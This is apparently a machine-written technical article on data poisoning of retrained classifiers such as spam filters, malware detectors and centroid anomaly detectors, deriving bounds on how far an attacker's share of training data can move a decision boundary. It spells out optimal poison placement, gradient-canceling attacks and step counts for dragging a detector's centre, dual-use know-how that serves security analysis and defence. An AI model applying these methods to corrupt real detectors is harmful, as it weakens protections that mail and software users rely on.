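# Data poisoning of retrained classifiers: how far an adversary's share of the training data can move the decision boundary

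## Retrained classifiers and the adversary's share of their training data

In a data poisoning attack, the attacker adds chosen examples to a machine-learning system's training data so that the trained model makes errors that suit the attacker. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, dates the first known case to 2006, when researchers corrupted a program that generated signatures for network worms. Spam filters, malware detectors and intrusion detectors are natural targets because their operators repeatedly retrain them on material that anyone can send in. The harm an attacker can do depends largely on their share of the training data and on whether the effect of one retraining carries over to the next.

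### Classifiers and why operators retrain them

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, such as spam and legitimate mail. It takes a list of numbers, called features, computed from each input. In the Android data used in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (Yang, Lie and Papernot, 2026), each app is represented by 16,978 zeros and ones, each recording whether the app contains a particular component. An input is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. The classifier divides that space into regions, and the decision boundary is the surface where the assigned class changes.

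A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the sum with a threshold, so its boundary is flat (a line with two features, a plane with three). Other classifiers have closed boundaries. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) analysed an outlier detector whose boundary is a sphere of fixed radius centred on the mean of the training points. It accepts points inside the sphere as normal and flags the rest. The detector is crude, but it is easy to analyse because its boundary can move only when its centre moves.

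Training determines the position of the decision boundary. In *SoK*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) describe a model as a function with adjustable parameters, and training as a search for the parameter values that bring its predictions closest to the labels in the training data, with a loss function measuring the mismatch. If the loss for the sphere is the squared distance from the centre to each point, the best centre is the mean of the points. So every training point affects the boundary to some degree, whoever supplied it.

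The usual guarantees of accuracy hold only while new inputs resemble the training data, and in security work they soon stop doing so. Some of the change is incidental, as when developers move to new compilers and libraries or sensor readings shift as an industrial plant runs. Attackers cause the rest deliberately. *Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, reports that malware authors often submit early versions of their programs to public scanning services and modify the code until nothing detects it. *The War Against Spam*, an early account of Gmail's filtering by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen, reported that the source and content of spam in a dedicated campaign can change by the hour. Attackers' tools have improved since. TechRadar's *New AI phishing engine plugs into six chatbots to rewrite blocked scams* describes a kit, on sale since March 2026, that uses a language model to rewrite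 a test message and resends it each time it lands in a spam folder.

Researchers call such change in the data concept drift. (Below, "drift" alone means movement of the decision boundary that builds up over several retrainings.) *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure how much accuracy models lose when concept drift is ignored. The team put Android malware in date order, cut it into batches of 50, and compared models trained once on the first batch with models retrained on every batch. The worst type of model with retraining averaged 93% accuracy, compared with 84% for the best type without it. The gap is probably too wide. The models told one malware family from another, which is easier to set up as an experiment than telling malware from harmless software. The team also tuned each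 model's settings on the same data used to score it, so a retrained model got settings fitted to every batch, while a static model got settings fitted only to the first. Still, few people in the field would dispute that retraining improves accuracy, and operators do retrain.

### One turn of the retraining loop

The first stage is the arrival of data, such as incoming mail, uploaded files and network traffic between machines. An adversary can get in most easily at this stage, because they only have to send something. Yang and colleagues assume an operator who draws recent samples from third-party platforms, where any user can upload, and who has too many samples to look closely at each one.

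The operator then adds some of the incoming data to the training set, using an admission rule to decide which points to include. The rule can be very simple. SpamAssassin, an open-source mail filter, has an automatic mode that adds messages scoring below a threshold (0.1 by default) to its training data as non-spam and high-scoring messages as spam. An outsider can't change this rule but can write messages that satisfy it. In the malware loop that Yang and colleagues built, a separate detector instead ranks incoming files by how much they differ from the training data, and the operator takes the top k (500 in most of the experiments) for inspection and retraining. An attacker here wants the poison to look unusual, so that it gets in, and the actual malware to look ordinary, so that no analyst opens it.

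In Yang and colleagues' loop, human analysts then label the data. Elsewhere antivirus tools or ordinary users do, and users include attackers. When someone marks a message as spam in Gmail, Google receives a copy and may analyse it, according to Google's *Report spam in Gmail*. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, counted at least four large-scale attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's classifier by reporting masses of spam as "not spam". Wrong labels can also appear with no effort from the attacker. Taylor and colleagues pointed out that if fewer than half of the recipients report a new kind of spam, most copies of it may enter the training data as legitimate mail. They used heuristics to reduce the problem.

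The operator refits the model on the training window, the set of past data points still used for training. An outside attacker normally has no access to this step and can influence it only through data they supplied or altered earlier. NIST classes direct tampering with a model's parameters separately, as model poisoning.

Finally, the new model goes into service, and outsiders can see whether it lets a message through, which spammers regularly test. These results don't move the boundary, but an attacker can use them to learn where it now lies and decide what to send before the next retraining. An adaptive attacker does this, choosing each point in response to the current model, while a static attacker fixes all the poison in advance.

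Real systems combine or reorder these steps. SpamAssassin's automatic mode uses a single score to both admit and label a message, and many operators label data before selecting it.

### Poisoning, evasion and the attacker's powers

Poisoning changes what the model learns, while evasion disguises an input so that it falls on the harmless side of a fixed decision boundary. Barreno and colleagues called attacks that alter training "causative" and attacks that only probe or exploit a finished model "exploratory".

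Yang and colleagues tested both evasion and poisoning with the same small change to a file's features, computed to push malware towards the harmless class. For evasion, they applied it to malware and submitted the result to the existing model. For poisoning, they applied it to harmless programs, which entered the training data correctly labelled "harmless", so that the retrained model would associate the pattern with harmless software. Malware that carries the pattern should then pass. The phishing kit that rewrites its messages is purely an evasion tool, but evasion can also lead to poisoning. Under a rule like SpamAssassin's, a message that evades the filter well enough becomes a training example of legitimate mail.

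How far the boundary might move depends on what the attacker can do. Here, the attacker can add training points but cannot edit or delete existing ones. The clean data, meaning the training data the attacker did not choose, therefore stays intact. This assumption suits an attacker who sends mail or uploads files but has no access to the operator's storage.

The attacker also knows the model, which is a generous assumption. Yang and colleagues gave their attacker only 10% of the initial training files, which the attacker used to build stand-in models in the hope that the attack would transfer. But secrecy is a weak defense, and Barreno and colleagues followed standard security practice in treating the learning algorithm as common knowledge. A limit proved against an attacker who knows everything also holds against one who knows less.

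The attacker's control over labels varies between systems, so each analysis needs to state it. A spammer with many accounts and a "not spam" button chooses both the message and its label. An attacker who uploads files for an antivirus tool to label chooses only the file, which researchers call clean-label poisoning. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) similarly sorts attacks by whether the attacker alters labels, inputs or both.

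Attackers also differ in the kind of error they want. One may want the classifier to miss something, such as a particular intrusion, which Barreno and colleagues call an integrity attack. Another may want it to flag harmless inputs, which raises the false-alarm rate (α), the share of harmless inputs that the classifier flags. Bursztein reports that people do this to get a competitor's content taken down or to take revenge. NIST describes an early experiment in which researchers trained a spam filter on spam containing many words from legitimate mail, and the filter began to reject legitimate mail. Barreno and colleagues use the term availability attack for one that causes so many errors of both kinds that the system becomes unusable, and raising false alarms alone need not do that.

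A single movement of the boundary can produce both false negatives and false positives. If the sphere moves far enough towards an intrusion that it used to flag, the classifier begins to pass the intrusion. The sphere's far side moves too, leaving some ordinary traffic outside, which the classifier now flags.

### Adversarial fraction, odds and displacement

The adversarial fraction, ν, is the attacker's share of the training data in one retraining, or of the data stream. With n clean points and m adversarial ones, ν = m/(n + m). Because the attacker adds points without replacing any, it often helps to use the poisoning odds instead, which are the number of adversarial points per clean point, m/n = ν/(1 − ν). When ν is 10%, the odds are 1/9, or about 0.111.

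| Adversarial fraction ν | Poisoning odds ν/(1 − ν) | Adversarial points per 10,000 clean points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 101 |
| 5% | 0.053 | 526 |
| 10% | 0.111 | 1,111 |
| 20% | 0.250 | 2,500 |
| 50% | 1 | 10,000 |

The adversary's fraction of the training data, ν, and the corresponding odds, ν/(1 − ν), are nearly equal when the fraction is small and diverge as it grows. Some results are simpler in odds. Kearns and Li proved, in a result that Barreno and colleagues cite, that a learner can in general keep its error rate below ε only if ν is less than ε/(1 + ε), which is equivalent to the odds being less than ε. An attacker with 10% of the data therefore rules out, in the worst case, any guarantee of an error rate below 11.1%.

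An adversary's share depends on which data it is measured against. The Windows malware set in Yang and colleagues has 17,565 harmless files and 4,741 malicious ones. If the operator repeats malicious files until the classes are equal, the training set has 35,130 points. If an attacker then supplied all of the next 500 files admitted, their share would be 100% of the new data and 1.4% of the training data. Admission rules also change the share. If a rule throws out 5% of 9,000 clean points and none of 1,000 adversarial ones, the adversarial share rises from 10% to about 10.5%.

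Displacement, D, is how far the boundary, or the model's centre, has moved in the direction the attacker chose. If the detector has a radius, D is measured in radii, so if the radius is 10 and the centre has moved by 3, D is 0.3. Barreno and colleagues measure their attack on the sphere this way, which makes sense because the same shift matters more for a small sphere than for a large one. The critical fraction is the smallest adversarial fraction with which the attacker can reach a given displacement.

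An attack shows how far an adversary can move the decision boundary, and a bound limits how far any attack can move it. Suppose an attacker supplies 10% of the training points for a mean-centred sphere and places them all at the same point, one radius from the mean of the clean points. The new mean is nine tenths of the clean mean plus one tenth of the attacker's position, so the centre moves by 0.1 radii. A better attack might move it further. But if the admission rule rejects every point more than one radius from the clean mean and keeps all the clean points, no attack with 10% of the data can move the centre by more than 0.1 radii. The attack reaches this bound, so 0.1 radii is the maximum for this detector. Usually the attack falls short of the bound, and the maximum lies somewhere between them.

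A certificate is also a proved upper limit, but on the damage that any attack within the attacker's stated powers can do to a model trained on one particular dataset. The operator computes it from that dataset and must recompute it when the data changes. Many defences have neither a bound nor a certificate. NIST says that most defences in the field are empirical, adopted because they appear to work, and may fail against the next technique an attacker thinks of.

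### What can carry a shift into the next retraining

If an operator discards the old data every month, admits new data by a fixed rule, and fits a new model from scratch, an attack on January's model has no effect on February's. Poisoning 10% of the data then moves the decision boundary by the same amount each month. Drift can build up only if something carries the shift from one model to the next.

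The length of the training window can affect both how long poison persists and how large a share of the training data it makes up. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes that some operators retrain on batches that mix old and new data, so that the model retains old patterns. Old poison then stays in the training data, along with old clean data, until the window moves past it. The retraining experiment of Berruz Chungata and colleagues used a much shorter window. Each model was trained on only 30 samples from the current batch of the changing malware family, plus 30 fixed samples from another. Such a short window drops poison quickly, but three bad samples would make up 5% of the training data.

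When the current model decides which points enter the training data, one shift in the boundary can make further shifts possible. In Barreno and colleagues' analysis, the detector retrains only on points that it already classifies as normal. Once poison has moved its sphere, the detector admits points that it would have refused before, and the attacker can place the next batch further out. If the clean data stays where it was and outweighs the poison in every round, the shift can level off, in the simplest case at ν/(1 − ν) radii. SpamAssassin's designers seem to have seen the danger, because its automatic learning mode ignores the score of the Bayesian rules, which learn from past mail, when it chooses which messages to learn from.

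The adversary's remaining route is through the previous model's parameters. Yang and colleagues retrained from scratch, so their models inherited nothing directly. In online learning, the operator adjusts the existing parameters as new points come in, and Papernot and colleagues warn that an adversary can slowly alter such a model with crafted inputs. Even if the operator has since deleted every poisoned example, the next update starts from parameters that those examples helped to set.

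## How far a single retraining can move the boundary

### Means and medians in one dimension

Suppose a detector measures only the length of each message and accepts any message whose length is within a fixed distance of a centre. The operator recomputes the centre at each retraining, and the boundary moves with it, as it does for the sphere.

If the centre is the mean, and the attacker places all the poison at distance a from the clean mean, the centre moves by νa, where ν is the poisoned share of the training data. With ν = 0.1, poison 5 kilobytes away moves the centre by 0.5 kilobytes, and poison 5,000 kilobytes away moves it by 500 kilobytes. Unless the operator limits message length, the attacker can make a as large as needed, so one poisoned message among 10,000 can move the centre any distance.

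The median, the value with half the data on each side, is much harder to move. The attacker moves it furthest by putting all the poison above the clean data. The half of the data below the new median is then entirely clean, so if F is the share of the clean data below the new median, (1 − ν)F = 1/2 and F = 1/(2(1 − ν)). With ν = 0.1, F is 0.556, so the median moves from the 50th percentile of the clean data to the 55.6th, however long the attacker's messages are. If clean lengths follow a normal distribution, this is a shift of 0.14 standard deviations. At ν = 1/2, F reaches 1, the top of the clean data, and an attacker with more than half of the data can put the median anywhere.

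Even if an attacker can shift the median by only a few percentiles, its value can change a lot. Suppose 52% of clean messages are 1 kilobyte long and 48% are 11 kilobytes long. An attacker with 10% of the training data can move the median from the 50th to the 55.6th percentile of the clean data, which raises it from 1 to 11 kilobytes. The same attacker could raise the mean by only 0.52 kilobytes if no message could be longer than 11 kilobytes.

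Both results follow from the loss that each centre minimises. The mean minimises the average squared distance to the data, so a point's pull on the mean grows with its distance. The median minimises the average absolute distance, so every point pulls equally hard and a distant point cannot drag the median away. In the example with two lengths, however, the average loss is almost flat between 1 and 11, so a small extra pull carries the minimum across the gap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, describes the same problem for training in general, where changing one example can move the trained model a long way if the loss is nearly flat around its minimum. A useful bound therefore needs a cap on each example's pull and some guaranteed curvature.

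### A bound for regularised training

Regularisation provides the curvature. The operator adds a penalty, (λ/2)‖w‖², to the average loss, where w is the list of the model's parameters, ‖w‖ is its length and λ sets the penalty's strength. Suppose the loss is convex, meaning that it never curves downwards as w changes, and that no example's gradient (the direction and rate of steepest increase in its loss as w changes) is longer than G. Let L_c and L_p be the average losses on the clean data and the poison, and let w_c and w_p be the parameters that clean and poisoned training give.

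1. Clean training ends where the gradient of L_c plus the penalty is zero, so at w_c the gradient of L_c equals −λw_c.
2. Poisoned training minimises (1 − ν)L_c + νL_p + (λ/2)‖w‖². At w_c, the gradient of this sum is ν times the difference between the gradients of L_p and L_c. Neither of those is longer than G, so the result is no longer than 2νG.
3. The penalty gives the poisoned objective a curvature of at least λ in every direction. Its gradient is zero at w_p and grows by at least λ for each unit of distance from there. A point where the gradient is no longer than 2νG must therefore lie within 2νG/λ of w_p.

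So ‖w_p − w_c‖ ≤ 2νG/λ. No smaller formula in ν, G and λ could hold in general, because an attacker can reach this bound when the trained w is the mean of the points. This is the case with a loss of −w·x for each point x and λ = 1. If every point lies within distance R of the origin, then G = R and the bound is 2νR. If the clean data all sits at one end of the allowed range, the attacker reaches the bound by placing the poison at the other end.

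For a linear classifier, a limit on how far the parameters can move also limits which labels can change, because the sign of the score, w·x, decides the class. If no input is longer than R, the attack changes any score by at most 2νGR/λ, so an input can change label only if its margin, the size of its score, is no greater than this. The bound holds in both directions, so an operator who has only the poisoned model, but knows an upper limit on ν, can conclude that any input whose margin under that model exceeds the bound would get the same label from the clean one.

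For logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, with inputs no longer than 1 (so G = 1) and λ = 0.1, 1% poison causes a shift of at most 0.2, so only inputs with scores between −0.2 and 0.2 can change class. With 10% poison, the limit rises to 2, which is too loose to be useful for this model.

The proof does not cover the intercept, the constant added to the score, if the program leaves it out of the penalty, as many do. The attacker may then be able to shift the boundary parallel to itself. Some programs also add the penalty to the total loss instead of the average, so λ in the formula shrinks as the training set grows.

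A larger λ lowers the limit, and *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning* (2023) found that attacks raised the error of regularised models only slightly. It also found that the best λ depended heavily on where the poison lay, and was much larger where a poison point had more influence. An operator who tunes λ on clean data may therefore set it too low. But a larger λ also shrinks w, and the position of the boundary depends only on the direction of w, so halving the shift in w does little to reduce the boundary's movement if w has halved too.

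The limit depends on ν, G and λ, but not on the previous model. If an operator retrains from scratch every month, with inputs of bounded size and a fixed λ, each month's model lies within 2νG/λ of the model that month's clean data would have given, so the shift does not accumulate. Keeping old data in the training window does not change this, because the poison's share of the window is an average of its shares in the batches and cannot exceed the largest of them. By switching direction, the attacker can make two successive models differ by up to 4νG/λ even when the clean data does not change, but each model is still within 2νG/λ of its clean counterpart. The argument requires a fixed limit on input size, so it does not cover a limit set by the current model.

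### Parameters that poison can reach

The bound says how far any attack can move the parameters. An attacker may instead have a particular model in mind and want to know how much poison it takes to produce it. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, answered this by looking at where training stops. For a target w, let g be the average gradient of the clean data at w, and g_p the average gradient of the poison. Training can stop at w only if the two cancel:

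(1 − ν)g + νg_p = 0, or equivalently g + odds × g_p = 0.

With a convex loss, any w that satisfies this condition is a minimum. With a neural network, w may not be a minimum, and training may end up somewhere else, so cancellation is necessary but not sufficient for training to reach w.

In logistic regression, the condition becomes a threshold. Let each input x have a label y of +1 or −1, and let z = yx. The signed score t = w·z is positive when the classifier is right. The gradient for one example is −z/(1 + e^t), and its dot product with w is −t/(1 + e^t), which has a minimum of about −0.278 at t ≈ 1.28. The product is small for examples near the boundary, because t is close to zero, and for examples that the target model classifies correctly with great confidence, because the gradient is close to zero.

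Multiplying the cancellation condition by w gives ⟨w, g⟩ + odds × ⟨w, g_p⟩ = 0, where ⟨w, g⟩ is the product of w and g. Since ⟨w, g_p⟩ is at least −0.278, the target is out of reach whenever the odds are below

max{⟨w, g⟩/0.278, 0}.

If the attacker can use inputs of any size, this much poison is also enough. When ⟨w, g⟩ is positive, the attacker can put every poison point at z = 1.28 g/⟨w, g⟩. Each point then has a signed score of 1.28 and a gradient pointing exactly opposite to g, and the poison gradient cancels g at the threshold odds. When ⟨w, g⟩ is negative, any share of poison is enough, however small.

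The earlier limit of 2 was useless because no score can reach it. With a penalty, the same multiplication by w shows that λ‖w‖² is at most the constant 0.278 for any training data, so with λ = 0.1 the length of w is at most 1.67. Step 2 of the proof can be tightened, because the gradient of L_c at w_c has length λ‖w_c‖, which may be much less than G. The limit becomes ν(G/λ + ‖w_c‖), which is at most 1.17 here, and scores above that are safe.

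Least-squares regression, which fits numbers by minimising squared errors, has no threshold. For any target w and any odds above zero, the attacker can place every poison point at x = g with the label w·g + 1/odds. Each poison point then has gradient −g/odds, so the poison cancels the clean data's gradient. With odds of 0.01, each label is 100 away from the model's prediction. As with the mean, a point has more pull the worse it fits. Lu and colleagues compare this with a known result in robust statistics, that one bad point can make such a model's parameters arbitrarily large. Their result is stronger because the attacker can choose the exact parameters, but it requires that the attacker can use any number as a label. If an operator uses least squares to classify, with labels fixed at +1 and −1, the product for one example is t² − t, which never falls below −0.25, so there is a threshold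 again.

### The same boundary at different odds

The threshold for reaching particular parameters can be higher than the amount of poison needed to produce the same decision boundary, because scaling the parameters changes the threshold but not the boundary. Suppose the target w misclassifies every clean point with a signed score of −1. Then ⟨w, g⟩ = 1/(1 + e^−1) = 0.731, and the threshold odds are 0.731/0.278 = 2.63, so the attacker would have to supply 72% of the training data. Dividing w by ten leaves the boundary unchanged but changes the signed scores to −0.1. The product falls to 0.0525 and the threshold odds to 0.19, or 16% of the data. Dividing by ten again lowers the odds to about 0.018. If inputs can be any size, the threshold therefore sets no lower limit above zero on the poison needed to reverse this boundary.

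The attacker makes up for the smaller share by placing the poison farther from the origin. If the clean points lie at distance 1, the best poison for the shrunken target lies at distance 12.8. If the operator rejects inputs longer than 1, the attacker's best option is to put the poison at distance 1 with the wrong label. The gradients then cancel at odds of e^s, where s is the length of w. For s = 1 the odds are 2.72, close to the threshold for unlimited inputs. For s = 0.1 they are 1.11, compared with 0.19 for unlimited inputs. As s approaches zero, the odds fall toward a lower limit of 1.

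The odds approach 1 in this example because every clean point is as far from the boundary as the input limit allows. More generally, when the weights are small, all the scores are close to zero and every gradient is close to −z/2. A strongly regularised logistic model therefore points in the direction of

(average clean z) + odds × (average poison z).

Let M be the length of the average clean z. M is also the clean data's average normalised margin, which is the average distance of the clean points from the boundary perpendicular to the average clean z, with points on the wrong side counted as negative. The average poison z is no longer than 1, so the attacker can reverse the model only if the odds exceed M. Changing the length of the weights does not lower this threshold. The critical fraction is 33% if M is 0.5 and 9% if M is 0.1.

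Below those odds, the attacker can still tilt the boundary, but by at most arcsin(odds/M), the largest angle by which adding a vector of length "odds" can turn a vector of length M.

| Adversarial fraction ν | Largest tilt, M = 0.1 | Largest tilt, M = 0.3 | Largest tilt, M = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.8° | 1.9° | 1.2° |
| 5% | 32° | 10° | 6.0° |
| 10% | any angle | 22° | 13° |
| 20% | any angle | 56° | 30° |

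These figures assume small weights, a boundary through the origin, and an attacker who controls labels. The poison that reverses the boundary consists of typical inputs from one class labeled as the other, so an attacker who can only upload files for someone else to label cannot supply it directly.

### Attacks on real data

Lu and colleagues tested their threshold with an attack called Gradient Canceling. They first altered a trained model's parameters directly to find a damaging target, then adjusted poison points until the gradients at that target came as close as possible to cancelling, and then retrained from scratch. On a toy problem with two features, the attack reduced logistic regression's accuracy from 100% to zero only when the odds reached the predicted threshold. They also attacked models trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

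| Model and data | Clean accuracy | Points lost at odds 0.03 | At odds 0.1 | At odds 1 | Points lost by overwriting the parameters | Threshold odds for that target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | 92.4% | 23.0 | 63.8 | 67.0 | 70.9 | 1.15 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 99.1% | 9.6 | 20.1 | 23.8 | 24.8 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-18 network, CIFAR-10 | 95.0% | 13.7 | 16.4 | 18.3 | 21.7 | 1.29 |

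At odds of 0.03, the stronger of the two earlier attacks tested for comparison lowered the accuracy of the small network by 2.0 points and that of the CIFAR-10 network by 6.0, much less than the new attack did. The logistic regression results also show that the threshold for reaching one target is a poor guide to how much damage an attack can do. At odds of 0.1, less than a tenth of the listed threshold, the attack did 90% of the damage of the target model. The listed thresholds come from the formula for two classes. The proved threshold for ten classes is about four times lower, but at roughly 0.29 it is still well above 0.1, so the attack could not have reproduced the target at those odds.

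When Lu and colleagues clipped the poison to the range of the clean data, the loss at odds of 0.1 fell from 63.8 points to 26.8 for logistic regression, and from 20.1 to 12.5 for the small network. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, have since used the threshold to estimate how much poison it takes to change the label of a single image.

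Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* that, for idealised, normally distributed data, linear classifiers resist poisoning if the classes are far apart, vary little and leave the attacker only a small set of allowed inputs. This agrees with the calculation for small weights, which depends on the margin relative to the longest allowed input. They also ran the strongest available attacks on linear support vector machines, another kind of linear classifier, at odds of 3%. The added error was under 4 points for two pairs of MNIST digits, about 9 for images of dogs and fish, and over 30 for the Enron email data, which researchers use to test spam filters. Removing the 3% of Enron messages nearest the boundary left the added error above 30 points, so a few borderline messages do not explain it. These numbers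 come from particular attacks, so a better attack might do more damage to the digits.

### Kearns and Li's limit

These results all concern particular training methods. Kearns and Li's *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* bounds the adversarial fraction ν that any learning algorithm can tolerate, even with unlimited data and computing time. As stated earlier, ν must be below ε/(1 + ε) for an error rate below ε.

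The proof uses two situations that the learner cannot tell apart. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, gives a short version. Suppose there are two possible inputs, u and v, and two candidate rules that agree on u and disagree on v. Clean data contains v with probability ε. The attacker always sends v with the wrong label, whichever rule is true. If ε is 10% and the attacker supplies 100 examples for every 1,000 clean ones, the training data contains 900 copies of u, 100 copies of v with the right label and 100 copies of v with the wrong one. Exchanging the two rules gives exactly the same data. A learner that picks the right rule in one case therefore picks the wrong one in the other, where it misclassifies every v, which is 10% of clean inputs. The attacker's odds, meaning the ratio of its examples to clean ones, are 0.1 here, so its share of the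 training data is ν = 9.1%. An attacker with a larger share can cause the same error by sending honest examples with the rest.

Several assumptions make this limit possible:

- The attacker chooses both inputs and labels, and knows the true rule and the state of the learner.
- The learner must succeed for every possible distribution of clean data, including one designed to defeat it.
- The class of rules must contain rules that agree on some inputs and differ on others, which nearly every useful class does.
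- The classifier always gives the same label to the same input.

A spam filter with 9.1% poison can misclassify less than 10% of its mail without contradicting the theorem, because real mail may have no ambiguous group of messages of the right size.

The placement of the wrong labels matters more than their number. The adversary in the proof does so much damage because every wrong label lands on v. Diochnos contrasts the limit with random label errors. If chance flips each label with probability η, a rule with true error e disagrees with a fraction η + (1 − 2η)e of the labels. As long as η is below one half, a better rule still disagrees with fewer labels, so with enough data a learner can find a good rule even when 40% of the labels are wrong.

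Choosing the rule with the fewest errors on the training data reaches the limit, apart from sampling error. If some rule fits all the clean data, it makes mistakes on at most a fraction ν of the training set, so the chosen rule does too. Even if all the chosen rule's mistakes fall on clean points, its error on the clean data is at most ν/(1 − ν). If the best rule already has some clean error, poison adds at most the same amount to it. Blanc (2026), in *Robust Learning with Optimal Error*, showed that a classifier that may answer at random can halve the worst-case error when some rule fits the clean data. In the example, tossing a coin on v gives 5% error whichever rule is true. With 10% poison, the limit falls from 11.1% to 5.6%. Blanc also showed that an ordinary classifier can do about as well if no single input makes up a large part of the data.

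In the Enron result, at odds of 3%, minimising the number of training errors would have added about 3 points of error, but the support vector machine added over 30. The difference comes from the support vector machine's loss function, which penalises a misclassified point in proportion to how far it is on the wrong side, so one extreme point can outweigh many ordinary ones. Operators accept this because minimising the number of errors is computationally hard. Diochnos gives a proof that finding the rule with the fewest errors is NP-hard (researchers know no efficient method and doubt that one exists), even for rules that only check whether certain features are all present. Much of the damage in practice may therefore come from the training method, which the operator can change, for example to a robust method designed for poisoned data.

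More data helps a learner get near the limit but does not raise it. *Sample-efficient strategies for learning in the presence of noise*, by Cesa-Bianchi, Dichterman and colleagues, proves that a learner needs on the order of ε/Δ² + d/Δ examples, where Δ is the gap between the limit, ε/(1 + ε), and the actual ν, and d measures how flexible the class of rules is. For ε = 0.1, reducing the gap from 0.01 to 0.001 raises the first term from 1,000 to 100,000.

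An attacker who can edit the training data is stronger than one who can only add to it. To outnumber the correct labels in a group of examples, an attacker who adds data needs slightly more than one new example for each clean one, while an attacker who edits needs to flip only slightly more than half of the labels. Diochnos gives an example where flipping just over ε/2 of all the labels makes ordinary error minimisation produce a classifier with an error of at least ε. An attacker who controls 10% of the data can thus cause nearly 20% error by editing, compared with 11.1% by adding.

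Editing training data can be dangerous even when every label is correct. *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) considers an attacker who sees all m training examples and replaces some of them with other correctly labelled ones. If a bad outcome would have happened by chance with probability at least one over some fixed power of m, the attacker can make it almost certain by replacing about √m examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a million examples, that is about 1,000, or 0.1%. This is consistent with the limits on movement, because random sampling already shifts a mean of bounded values by an amount proportional to 1/√m, and √m examples are a fraction 1/√m of the data. The attacker can choose the direction in which the model moves, but can move it only about as far as chance could have.

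## How drift builds up over many retrainings

The limit on a single retraining assumed a fixed cap on the size of inputs. Many anomaly detectors, which learn what normal inputs look like and flag the rest, instead accept as training data any input that falls inside their current boundary, so the cap moves with the model. Researchers have calculated how far an attacker who exploits this repeatedly can move the mean-centred sphere that Barreno and colleagues described.

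### The centroid detector

The analysis grew out of work on virus and intrusion detectors. In *Attacking a Hypersphere Learner*, Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019) trace it to a 2005 thesis by Blaine Nelson and a 2006 paper by Nelson and Anthony Joseph. In *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, Nelson (2010) recalls that the team building an email virus detector had never considered that its training data might contain malicious examples. That detector used a more complicated boundary than the sphere Nelson later analysed.

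*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2012) calls the sphere method centroid anomaly detection and lists several intrusion detection systems that used it. The method needs little computation, and with suitable hardware it can process more than 3 gigabits of traffic a second. With a kernel function, the same calculation can draw boundaries much more complicated than a sphere in the original input space.

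The model makes these assumptions:

- The detector starts with n clean points, and their mean is the starting centre, where D = 0.
- It retrains after every arrival, and admits the new point only if that point lies within the sphere's radius, r, of the current centre.
- The radius r never changes. Kloft and Laskov defend this on practical grounds: operators usually set the radius by hand after looking at false alarms, and a radius that updated itself would give the attacker a second thing to poison.
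- The attacker has the powers assumed so far, and so always knows where the centre is. In practice, an attacker who can record traffic to the same server can estimate the centre well, because the recording contains roughly the data on which the detector trains.

The attacker wants the detector to accept one particular input, such as a web request that exploits a flaw in a server. If that input lies 0.2 radii outside the boundary, the attacker has to move the centre that far towards it, so D must reach 0.2.

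Biometric systems can have the same weakness if they add each accepted sample to the user's stored template, as some do to keep up with changes in the person's appearance or behaviour. *Biometric Backdoors* (2019) describes an attacker who crafts samples that lie just within the accepted region and uses them to move the boundary until the system accepts the attacker's own biometric trait as the user's.

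### Why the best poison sits on the edge

When the detector admits a point, its centre moves a fraction w of the way towards that point. The attacker chooses where the point goes but cannot change w, which depends on how many points the detector averages. The centre's progress towards the target is w times the point's distance from the old centre, measured along the line from that centre to the target.

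That distance is greatest, at w radii, when the point lies on the boundary, directly between the centre and the target. A point halfway to the boundary on the same line moves the centre half as far. A point on the boundary but 60° off the line also moves the centre half as far toward the target, because only half of the point's distance from the centre is in that direction. A point beyond the boundary has no effect because the detector rejects it.

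In this model, the attacker does best by taking the largest possible step every time. That step is w radii wherever the centre is, so taking a smaller step now can't make a later one larger. The same holds if clean data pulls the centre back between attack points, because a centre that is further along before the pull is still further along after it.

The argument depends on an admission rule that rejects distant points. If the rule instead favours the most unusual files, as the one used by Yang and colleagues does, the radius does not limit the effect of a single poison point.

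### An attacker who supplies all the new data

In the worst case, the attacker supplies every point after the first n. The resulting drift depends on whether the detector ever discards old points.

If it keeps every point, the first attack point is one of n + 1 and moves the centre by 1/(n + 1) radii. The second moves it by 1/(n + 2), and so on. After i attack points,

D = 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i).

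Each term 1/m is smaller than the area under the curve 1/t between m − 1 and m. The whole sum is therefore smaller than the area between n and n + i, which gives the logarithmic law:

D ≤ ln(1 + i/n).

The attacker therefore needs at least n(e^D − 1) points to achieve a displacement of D. This number grows exponentially with D because each poison point that the detector stores makes the centre harder to move.

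With a fixed window, the detector drops one old point whenever it admits a new one, and the centre never gets heavier. The simplest version stores only the centre and moves it 1/n of the way towards each new point, which amounts to removing an average point each time. Every attack point then adds exactly 1/n, and the law is linear:

D = i/n.

For a detector with n = 1,000, the attacker needs about this many points:

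| Rule for old data | D = 0.1 | D = 1 | D = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every point | 105 | 1,720 | 19,100 |
| Fixed window, remove an average point | 100 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

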